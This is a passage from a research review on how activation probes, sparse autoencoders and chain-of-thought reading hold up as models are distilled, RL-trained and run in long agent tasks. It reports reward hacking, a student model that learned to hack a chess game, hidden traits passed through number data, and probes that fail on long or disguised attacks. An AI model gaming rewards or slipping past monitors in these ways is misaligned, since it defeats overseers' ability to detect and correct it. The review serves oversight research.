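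| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908, 0.669) | Distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | +0.042 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | +0.017 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899, 0.702) | Distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | +0.027 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931, 0.840) | Distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | −0.015 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | +0.006 | +0.011 |

The safety direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC hardly fell anywhere and often rose. A small loss is still possible, because the confidence interval for the change in AUC on XSTest extends down to −0.045 for the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Tsatsos notes that the true uncertainty is larger because the rounds of testing shared most of their training prompts. The agreement across four model families and two sets of prompts is more convincing than any single figure.

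The table compares each probe's performance on the successor with its performance on the base. Comparing it with a new probe trained on the successor is a tougher test, because the successors' activations separate safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than the base models' do. On XSTest, the new probes beat the old ones in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. On OR-Bench, the gap was about 0.06 for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Reusing the old probes was safe in these tests, but refitting them would have improved performance.

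### Why the rotation cost so little

Suppose that the average activation is (0, 0) for safe prompts and (2, 0) for unsafe ones, and that both classes scatter equally in every direction. A probe that uses only the first coordinate separates the averages by 2. If further training turns the safety direction by 30 degrees, the unsafe average moves to (1.73, 1). The old probe then separates the averages by 1.73, which is cos 30° = 0.87 of the original separation, and after a 90-degree turn the separation would be zero.

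To compare this prediction with the results, Tsatsos converted each AUC into a class separation d′, the distance between the two classes' average scores in units of their spread:

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a separation of 2.09. Keeping 87% of that leaves 1.81, or an AUC of 0.90. So even if the rotation had its full effect, the AUC would fall by only about 0.03.

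On the distilled models, the base models' probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation achieved by probes built for the distilled models themselves, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the measured angles. A probe's score depends only on how far an activation lies along the probe's weight vector, so part of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the score.

Tsatsos calls this pattern exploratory because it rests on four models, and it didn't hold for instruction tuning. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, the probe should have kept 95% of the separation after a rotation of 17 degrees, but it kept 88%. The angle is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works. Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts, including one for whether a prompt starts with "How".

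### Wording, thresholds and false alarms

The probes partly detect the wording of the prompt, which is the same whichever model processes it. Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text alone, using short sequences of characters. It reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, only 0.03 below the probe for Llama-3.1-8B. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that merely sound harmful. Sensitivity to alarming language could survive distillation even if a deeper representation of harm did not.

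The same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of those benign prompts on the distilled models. The AUC doesn't reflect this change because it doesn't depend on a threshold. A developer who moved a probe to a distilled model without resetting its threshold could get many more false alarms, even though the probe ranked prompts about as well as before.

Tsatsos tested the probes only on prompts, not on the long reasoning that the distilled models were built to write.

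### Reinforcement learning checkpoints that barely moved

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared distilled models with models trained from the same bases by RL alone. On the same prompts, the average cosine similarity between a distilled model's activations and its base model's was 0.79 to 0.96 (an angle of roughly 16 to 38 degrees). For the RL models, it was at least 0.9998 (an angle of at most about 1 degree), and the AUC of the base model's probe changed by at most 0.002.

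These RL models are weak evidence about whether probes generally still work after RL, because RL had hardly changed the models. They also came from a single project, SimpleRL-Zoo, and the measurements covered only prompts, where post-training tends to have the least effect. The prolonged RL run in Chan and colleagues' comparison changed the model's activations on reasoning text far more, and a frontier laboratory's RL could do the same.

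### Where old probes fail

A broader test found many more failures. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of probe on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after twelve routine updates. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, did little harm to the probes. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, did much more. It lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the variant, and left about 14% of the probes with an AUC below 0.70.

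The result depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all the updates, large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes for personal information, 36% for probes for harmful requests, and only 8% for a probe trained to separate XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones. Tsatsos used the same XSTest prompts and labels, so the good results for distillation may partly reflect an unusually durable probe. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan tested six fixed layers.

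Duan suggests that narrow properties, such as whether a text contains a real telephone number, may depend on directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. One of the LoRA adapters had also been trained to remove personal information, so it may have altered the representation that the probe used. In a smaller check, probes on the models' responses lost 0.082 of AUC, while probes on the prompts lost 0.030. The larger loss on responses is a reason to be cautious about extending Tsatsos's result to reasoning text.

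The information usually survived. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. An easier repair needed no labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a matrix that maps the new activations onto the old ones, and applied the old probe to the result. In the two-number model from the first section, that matrix would swap the coordinates back. This repair worked in all 111 cases that needed one, although Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half the loss. For personal information, the AUC returned almost exactly to its original level of about 0.855.

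### Dictionaries that still fit, with features that respond differently

Replacing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes much more compute than replacing a probe, so it matters more whether an SAE trained on a base model still works on a model fine-tuned from it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this early on with Mistral-7B in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*. They replaced the activations at a middle layer of the chat model with an SAE's reconstruction and measured the model's loss when predicting text. The loss was 1.70 with the real activations and 10.37 with the activations set to zero. According to figures that Tsatsos cites, the base model's SAE recovered 98.85% of that difference, and an SAE trained on the chat model recovered 99.01%. Those percentages correspond to losses of about 1.80 and 1.79.

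Almost any reasonable reconstruction looks good compared with setting a whole layer to zero, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is unrealistic. They also excluded unusually large activations, under 1% of the total, which the transferred SAEs reconstructed badly. The method failed outright on Gemma v1 2B, whose chat training had changed the weights much more than usual. But repairs took little data. On Mistral-7B, adapting the base SAE using 5 million tokens gave results comparable to training an SAE from scratch on 800 million.

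An SAE can keep reconstructing activations well even as its features come to respond to different things. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them to the chat versions. The share of variance the SAEs failed to explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to conversations, but by only another 2% to 3% when the chat model replaced the base model.

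Galichin and colleagues then looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens for which the base and chat activations differed most. The two sets of 100 active features had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.1 to 0.5, so they shared about 18 to 67 features. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features become active rather than creating new ones.

Their main example is refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They ranked features by how much more strongly they responded to harmful instructions than to harmless ones. Only five features appeared in the top 64 for both the base and chat models. When they combined the chat model's top 64 features into one direction and removed it from the activations, the share of safe responses to harmful instructions fell from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the base model's top 64 features lowered it only to about 70%.

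Even when a base model's dictionary still fits its successor, a feature's label may not describe what the feature does after fine-tuning, and the dictionary may lack something that fine-tuning added. These problems are harder to notice than a dictionary that no longer fits. The 64 chat features reproduced the real refusal direction only loosely, with a cosine of 0.51, and an SAE trained on the base model can't show whether the rest of that direction involves new features.

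### Probes that work across unrelated models

A direction in one model normally means nothing in another with a different base. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoided this problem by describing each activation through its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For an input x and anchors a₁ to aₖ, the description is:

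R(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(aₖ))]

Here g(x) is the vector made by joining the activations from all of a model's layers. The length of g differs between models, but R always has k entries, and each entry corresponds to the same anchor in every model.

The two-number model shows why this can help. The false statement at (2, −1) makes an angle of 27 degrees with an anchor at (1, 0) and 117 degrees with an anchor at (0, 1). After training swaps the coordinates, the statement lies at (−1, 2) and the anchors at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so both angles are unchanged. A probe trained on the angles would keep working where the original probe failed. The same holds for any rotation of all the activations together, but real training also moves them relative to one another.

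Bakker and Louizos used 300 to 600 anchors and applied probes trained on one model to another without labels from the second. Before each transfer, they chose the source probe that had worked best on other models. For predicting whether a solution to a math problem would be correct, the transferred probes had an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.818 for probes trained on the target model, so they kept 88% of the improvement over chance (0.5). The average was 85% for detecting unsafe responses and higher for trivia questions. In a test based on Duan's, probes that used angles also survived fine-tuning better than standard ones.

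Transferred probes can still fail when the information is present in the new model. On mathematics problems, probes transferred to OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B had an AUC of 0.524, barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. GPT-OSS was the only model in this test that sends each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks, but Bakker and Louizos couldn't tell whether that caused the failure. A developer would need some labelled examples from the new model to detect such a failure.

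### Traits that pass through unrelated-looking data

Distillation can also give a student traits that nobody would find by reading its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In the main experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and then have it continue lists of numbers. They remove any response that refers to the trait and fine-tune a student, a copy of the same original model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than it did before fine-tuning. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or chains of thought.

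A teacher model may pass on a topic rather than its attitude toward that topic. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) asked student models which animal they loved. The original model named cats in 8% of its answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 39% for students of a teacher told to hate cats.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original study, the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts from the teacher's base model, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, according to the summary in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee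 and colleagues, 2026).

Blank and colleagues offer a more concrete explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in one main direction, which slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including its numbers. A student with the same base can predict those numbers better by learning the same shift, which then affects its answers about animals. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher's activations as it generated the data, the student picked up almost none of the preference. In a model with a different base, the same numbers don't correspond to the same shift.

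Transfer does not strictly require a shared base, however. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between small models that differed in their initial weights, data, size or architecture. With number sequences, this transfer was much weaker. In the Pythia family, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base showed a stronger preference than any control model, typically by 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, typically by less than 1 point.

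On-policy distillation transferred preferences between different models more easily. Much of the signal came from the probabilities the teacher assigned to the animals' names, even though those names never appeared in the text.

DeepSeek-R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, but its distilled students were built on Qwen and Llama, so they don't meet the shared-base condition. A hidden preference would probably pass to them weakly, if at all. The condition is more likely to hold in the specialist recipes Lambert describes, if a laboratory trains the specialists from one base model and distils them into another copy of that model.

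Teachers can pass on more serious traits than a preference for owls. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on number sequences alone, answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and on none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by hacking the game. Its students, also trained on numbers, tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both experiments, students showed the trait much less often than their teachers, and how strongly it transferred depended on the details of training.

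Anyone who inspects only the training text could therefore approve a dataset that passes on a harmful trait. Rewriting the text may not prevent this, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that traits can persist through faithful paraphrases. A probe built to detect harmful requests also wouldn't detect an unrelated trait, such as a preference for cats.

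Comparing the student's internals with its base model's works better. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a test on a student that had acquired a preference for cats from training on numbers. The researchers averaged the difference between the two models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, then translated it into words. The ten most likely results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although an arrow symbol came first. Amjith and colleagues identified nearly every student's trait from the change in its weights. Egan and colleagues trained several students of the same teacher on different tasks and looked for the change they all shared. This method revealed the trait without any prior information about it.

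All of these methods require access to both the base model and the student, and the experiments used narrowly trained students. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. A trait acquired during a large and varied training run may therefore be much harder to find.

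## Concept directions that shift during long conversations and agent tasks

A model's activations depend on the text it has already processed as well as on its weights, so a direction can change its meaning partway through a conversation even though the weights stay the same. Reading a model during a long task is therefore a separate problem from working out how training on long tasks changes it. Most of the evidence so far is about the first problem, and very little compares a model before and after agent training.

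### A factuality direction that reverses

The clearest case comes from Google DeepMind. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, and mainly the version with 27 billion parameters. They compiled yes/no questions with known answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and showed the model each question with both answers. They recorded its activations as it processed the word "Yes" or "No", and fitted a linear probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. For any set of questions, they then computed a margin:

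margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the non-factual answer. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when they score lower.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should reverse all its answers. After a few exchanges the margin turned negative. A similar probe for ethical answers also reversed, as did both probes on another model, Qwen3-14B. But the factuality probe might only have been tracking which answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers refitted it with opposite-day examples in its training data, to find a direction that held whether or not the model was answering in reverse.

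The refitted probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers replayed both scripts to Gemma as if it had written the model's lines. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, while for general questions it had hardly changed. Gemma's own accuracy followed a similar pattern:

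| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The "factual" answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute, so the chakra result is the stronger evidence.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model reorganises its activations to fit the role it is playing, and they doubt that it changes anything like a belief. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung depending on which side Gemma was playing. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect, even though they were presented as Gemma's own writing. They also ended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, and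 the margin moved back towards zero but stayed negative. These results fit the role-playing explanation, although the study covers few conversations and does not identify the mechanism.

The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. Larger models may be more prone to it, or the smallest model may just use its context less.

### How a fixed probe misreads the model

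Suppose a probe's score is 2x, where x is an answer's position along the factual direction. Before the conversation, the right answer to a question about chakras lies at x = 1.5 and the wrong one at −1.5. Their scores are 3 and −3, which correspond to probabilities of 95% and 5% that each is factual, and the margin (the right answer's score minus the wrong one's) is 6. After the conversation, the right answer lies at −1 and the wrong one at 1, so the probabilities become 12% and 88% and the margin becomes −4. A monitor that used this probe to catch falsehoods would then flag the right answer and miss the wrong one.

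The developer would need a different direction that stays stable, or a probe that takes the conversation into account. Reversing the old probe's sign would not fix it, because the right answer to a physics question still lies at 1.5. Adding a second coordinate for the topic would not be enough either, because a linear probe gives x the same weight whatever the topic. Testing the old probe on general facts would not reveal the problem, because it still works on those.

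The same problem can affect steering. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to say "yes" when they added it to the activations just before the answer. After the chakra conversation, adding it made "yes" less likely on questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation it worked much as it had at the start. Testing the intervention only on the consciousness conversation would not have revealed the reversal.

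### Production probes and very long inputs

Long inputs can defeat a probe for a simpler reason, which Google DeepMind discovered while developing safeguards for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on very long prompts. Some contained a harmful request placed before, after or among whole repositories of code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

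| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
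| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens and learns the weights. Averaging over many tokens dilutes a short signal. Say a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 3, and every other token scores −1. With 100 other tokens, the average is 1, and the probe raises an alarm. With 899,900 other tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the request.

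The fix was to average scores over short windows and keep the highest average. In the example, the highest ten-token window scores 3 however long the prompt is. But a longer harmless prompt has more windows that could score high, so taking the maximum can cause false alarms. One variant caught every long attack but raised false alarms on 44% of the long harmless prompts. The attention probe with ten-token windows, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, missed few attacks and raised few false alarms. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

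The selected probe worked on long prompts without having been trained on any, so their activations must still have contained the signal in a form it could use. The earlier probes failed because of how they combined their scores, whereas in the chakra conversation the scores themselves became misleading. Both cases would look much the same to an operator, because a probe that had worked on short inputs would now miss what it was built to detect.

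Gradual and disguised attacks were harder for the probe to handle than length. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that began innocently and escalated over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. It missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. The researchers then used the probe alone for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts sent on, this combination had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini that draw on these findings. The study covers only what users send to the model, so it doesn't show whether a probe can track the model's own actions over a long task.

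### Reading an agent while it works

An agent's context changes with every action it takes. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested several interpretability tools on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it used live websites. At each step the agent had to choose from a list of available actions, but 33% of its 2,071 choices were not on the list, often because it tried to use a search box that didn't exist.

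A linear probe predicted these mistakes with an AUC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Steering with a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of them but spoiled 7% of valid actions. When the researchers changed the action list from JSON to a numbered list, the probe's accuracy fell substantially and steering lost much of its effect. The direction had apparently captured something about the layout as well as the mistake. An SAE trained on ordinary text helped even less, because the features that best separated valid from invented actions had no clear connection to the behaviour. Aghzal and colleagues note that no benchmark yet exists for testing interpretability tools on agents.

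Even when a probe detects what it should, its score may be a poor predictor of the agent's next action. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. They placed the models in a text-based household game with added shortcuts, such as choosing an easy grader, and computed a reward-hacking score from SAE features at each step. The score alone predicted bad actions in general with an average precision of 0.55, while random guessing would get about 0.53. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next token and facts about the situation raised the average precision to 0.69.

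The reward-hacking score was more useful for explicit cheating, which was much rarer. It raised average precision from about 0.03 to 0.13, and then adding uncertainty raised it only to 0.16. Among the Qwen models, the one with the highest average score was not the one that cheated most. A model can be disposed to cheat but have no opportunity, so monitoring its activations also requires information about which actions are available.

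Some concepts seem stable in agent settings. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports a compact direction for the decision to call a tool. The direction appeared in long prompts full of instructions and carried over to other tools, subjects and ways of phrasing the request. A choice that recurs in the same form at many steps may be easier to track than a plan or a judgement of what is true.

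### Comparing models before and after agent training

None of these findings shows that training on long tasks makes a model harder to read. Lampinen and colleagues, for example, did not train Gemma on the conversations. To measure the effect of training, researchers have to compare a model before and after training, and very few studies have done this with agent tasks.

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by RL to call tools. They used crosscoders in which some features could belong only to the trained model. On a test of 40 prompts, amplifying one such feature raised the share of responses that called a listed tool by 65 percentage points. The most important features responded to the markers and templates around a tool call. Similarly, the features that grew in Du and colleagues'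 mathematics runs were mostly about layout.

This is encouraging for interpretability, but the test was narrow. The crosscoder's design forces some features to be exclusive to the trained model, so their existence doesn't show that RL created them. The measure also counts any call to a listed tool as correct. In the paper's example, the steered model made up a user's request to split a list and then called a tool to do it. Simply passing the trained model's activations through the crosscoders had already raised its average score from 19% to 50%.

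In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found more change. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL to reason and then call tools. When no tool was available, the original model made one up in 35% of cases and the trained model in 90%. Training the model to call tools without reasoning first raised the rate only to 41%, so the reasoning seems to matter more than the tool training. RL on school mathematics problems, without tools, also made the model invent tools more often. Reasoning RL left the model's activations stable on inputs like those in training, but shifted them substantially in the early and middle layers on inputs about tools. That shift may therefore come from training a model to reason, rather than from agent training in particular.

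The choice of test text could easily hide such drift. *PRISM* (2026) used web pages, encyclopedia articles and school mathematics problems to compare three models before and after their RL stage. On a scale where 1 means identical geometry, similarity exceeded 0.998 at every layer. Those models were trained differently from Yin and colleagues' models, so the results don't conflict, but comparing models on ordinary text alone can't show that an agent's activations are stable.

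Other studies are less directly relevant. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) applied SAEs to successive checkpoints of small models that learned Tic-Tac-Toe through RL, but a game lasts at most nine moves. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a six-layer model that learned to predict goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. Linear probes could partly recover its current subgoal, with about 50% accuracy in the deeper layers, but they did worse once training passed 100,000 steps. Longer training on goal-directed behaviour might therefore make goals harder to read, though this model was tiny and learned by prediction. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals over the course of training to follow how the model came to recognise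 evaluations. That comparison tracked one behaviour through all of training and did not isolate the agent tasks.

A study that did isolate them would start from one base model and train one copy on short problems and another on long agent tasks, with similar amounts of compute. It would then test probes for goals, plans and deception at several points in a task, using both the original probes and refitted ones. Suppose that before agent training, a probe's AUC is 0.90 at the start of a task and 0.80 at the end, and that afterwards the figures are 0.88 and 0.60. The task itself costs the untrained model 0.10 and the trained model 0.28:

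(0.88 − 0.60) − (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.18

Agent training adds a loss of 0.18 to the loss caused by long tasks alone. If refitting the probes recovered this extra loss, the information would still be in the model and only the original probes would be out of date. The copy trained on short problems would show how much of the extra loss RL of any kind would have caused.

The comparison also has to use the same text for both checkpoints. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) points out that two checkpoints given the same task take different actions and end up in different situations. Their activations would then differ even if their weights processed text identically. One solution is to record one agent's run and replay it to both checkpoints. This is close to a method that Mehta and Datta (2026) call replay pairing in *Plans Fade Fast*. They replayed the same actions and observations to one model with and without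 the exchange in which it had written its plan. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference between the activations fell from 0.453 at the first action to 0.110 at the second. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time. They warn that replayed reasoning can restate the plan and blur the comparison. The study would also need runs that each checkpoint generated for itself, since a monitor would have to read those.

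### Memory as text, vectors or weights

Long tasks can produce more text than a model can take in at once, and deleting old messages hurts performance. In another of Mehta and Datta's tests, agents completed 57% of household tasks with their full history and 22% when the system kept only the instructions and the latest messages. Keeping the plan as well didn't help. Developers therefore have good reason to give agents a separate memory, and its format affects how much an overseer can read.

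With notes in ordinary text, a person or an automated monitor can check what the agent has stored, compare it with the record of its actions, and correct a false entry before the agent uses it. The notes may leave things out, but no special tool is needed to read them. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) contrasts such text with latent memory, which consists of activations or other vectors. *ElasticMem* (2026) shows how a model can take in vectors directly. The input normally consists of one vector E(x) for each token x, and the system appends memory vectors z to the sequence:

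X = [E(x₁), …, E(x_T), z₁, …, z_B]

A memory vector can lie anywhere in the space, so unlike each E(x), it may not correspond to a known token. SAEs trained on activations from text may also describe these inputs badly.

Developers already have some incentive to store an agent's memory as vectors. In text adventure games, an agent with the vector memory described in *Memorilla* (2026) completed 37.5% of new games within three attempts, compared with 25.0% for the same agent with its full history as text. An operator could still log everything the agent saw, but the log would not show which parts the memory passed to the model at a given step.

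Developers can make vector memory easier to inspect by training it so that the original text can be accurately reconstructed from the vectors, as *NextMem* (2026) does. An auditor could then decode what the agent had stored, although the vectors might also carry information that even a good reconstruction would miss. Memory trained only to improve the agent's results comes without such a decoder, so someone would have to build and test one.

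An agent can also store what it learns by changing its own weights. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) describes a method that keeps training a model on its own actions and observations during a task, and reports gains on household tasks and software repairs. With this method, the context and the weights both change while the agent works. A probe that developers had checked before the task would be reading a slightly different model after each update, and identical copies of an agent would become different from one another. Duan's label-free repair might help, since it needs only the same prompts run through the original and updated models. But developers would have to repeat it for every running agent as the weights changed, and it would restore the old probes without revealing what the agent had learned.

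## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and reasoning text that drifts from ordinary language

People can read a chain of thought without a probe or dictionary, but only while the model writes in a language they know. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, was an early sign that training for correct answers can change the language a model writes in.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to find out whether a base model could learn to reason from rewards alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The researchers placed no other constraint on the reasoning, because they suspected that human patterns of thought might hold the model back. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's single-try accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning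 grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. But the text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

Training included a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, but DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps. After the first replacement, the penalty measured the distance from a model that had already changed, so small shifts in language could add up over the run.

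### The cost of keeping to one language

For R1, the successor meant for general use, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning (RL):

language reward = words in the target language / all words

A chain of thought with 170 English words and 30 Chinese ones scores 0.85 if the target is English. DeepSeek added this score to the other rewards, so a correct answer with mixed reasoning (1 + 0.85) still beat a wrong answer in pure English (0 + 1). But the algorithm compares attempts at the same problem, so once every attempt is correct, only the language reward can separate them. The formula checks only which language each word belongs to, so a string of unrelated English words would score 1.

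DeepSeek tested how this reward affected a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. The model's language stayed consistent during RL with the reward and became steadily less consistent without it. With the reward, the model did about as well on mathematics and slightly worse on coding. The experiment found only a small loss on one of two benchmarks, in a model far smaller than R1, but later papers often cite it as evidence that making reasoning readable reduces performance.

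In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) looked for the stage of training that causes mixing. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B switched languages in 8.8% of its answers to Chinese mathematics problems, while QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same family, switched in 77.4%. In a smaller model, mixing increased during RL, and mixed answers were correct more often than answers in one language. Hardly any model switched on English problems. R1-Zero mixed languages less than R1 did (10.9% of Chinese problems versus 27.1%), the reverse of what DeepSeek described. Li and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because they always took the model's most likely next token.

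They then blocked all English words in QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on one benchmark but rose on questions from China's college entrance exam. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script improved accuracy. A language constraint can therefore lower or raise accuracy, depending on the language and the task. Blocking words in a finished model may also disrupt it more than training it to use one language would.

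Language mixing is a mild problem for monitoring, since a bilingual reader or a translation program can follow the text. Bilingual people also switch languages, often for a technical term. Text that makes no sense in any language would be a more serious problem.

### Illegible passages and a faulty server

Jose reported such text in a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. One passage from R1 included the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a". For the main test of R1, Jose took 100 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, removed the answer options, and collected three attempts at each. GPT-4o graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay about such reasoning, quotes average scores of 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for the Qwen reasoning model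 QwQ and about 3.3 for R1's distilled models.

Jose also removed the illegible passages to see whether the models needed them. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, report that this "considerably harms performance", and conclude that the text was useful to the models even though people couldn't read it. But removing passages also makes a model continue from text unlike what it normally writes, which could lower its accuracy even if the missing words carried no information. In another of Jose's tests, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness were only very weakly correlated overall.

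The result for R1 itself was unreliable. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on a different company's copy of R1. The average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no attempt scored above 5, whereas Jose's paper had reported 29.4% above 7. The second copy also got more answers right (40.5% against 36.6%) and fewer wrong (28.8% against 40.3%). The first company had probably set up the model incorrectly. Jose found this convincing and agreed that "bad inference setups" had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence.

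The grader may also have been a problem. Jose had heard that it gave poor scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes the limits of such graders and how hard it is to reproduce illegible reasoning in open models. Anyone using these scores should first check that the model performs as well as its developer reported.

A faulty server can't explain every case. DeepSeek observed poor readability in R1-Zero, its own model. OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that it used "marinade" over 8,000 times as often as people do, even on ordinary science puzzles. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applies R1-Zero's approach to a trillion-parameter model, still lists poor readability as a common fault of reasoning text.

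### Useful shorthand or leftover habit

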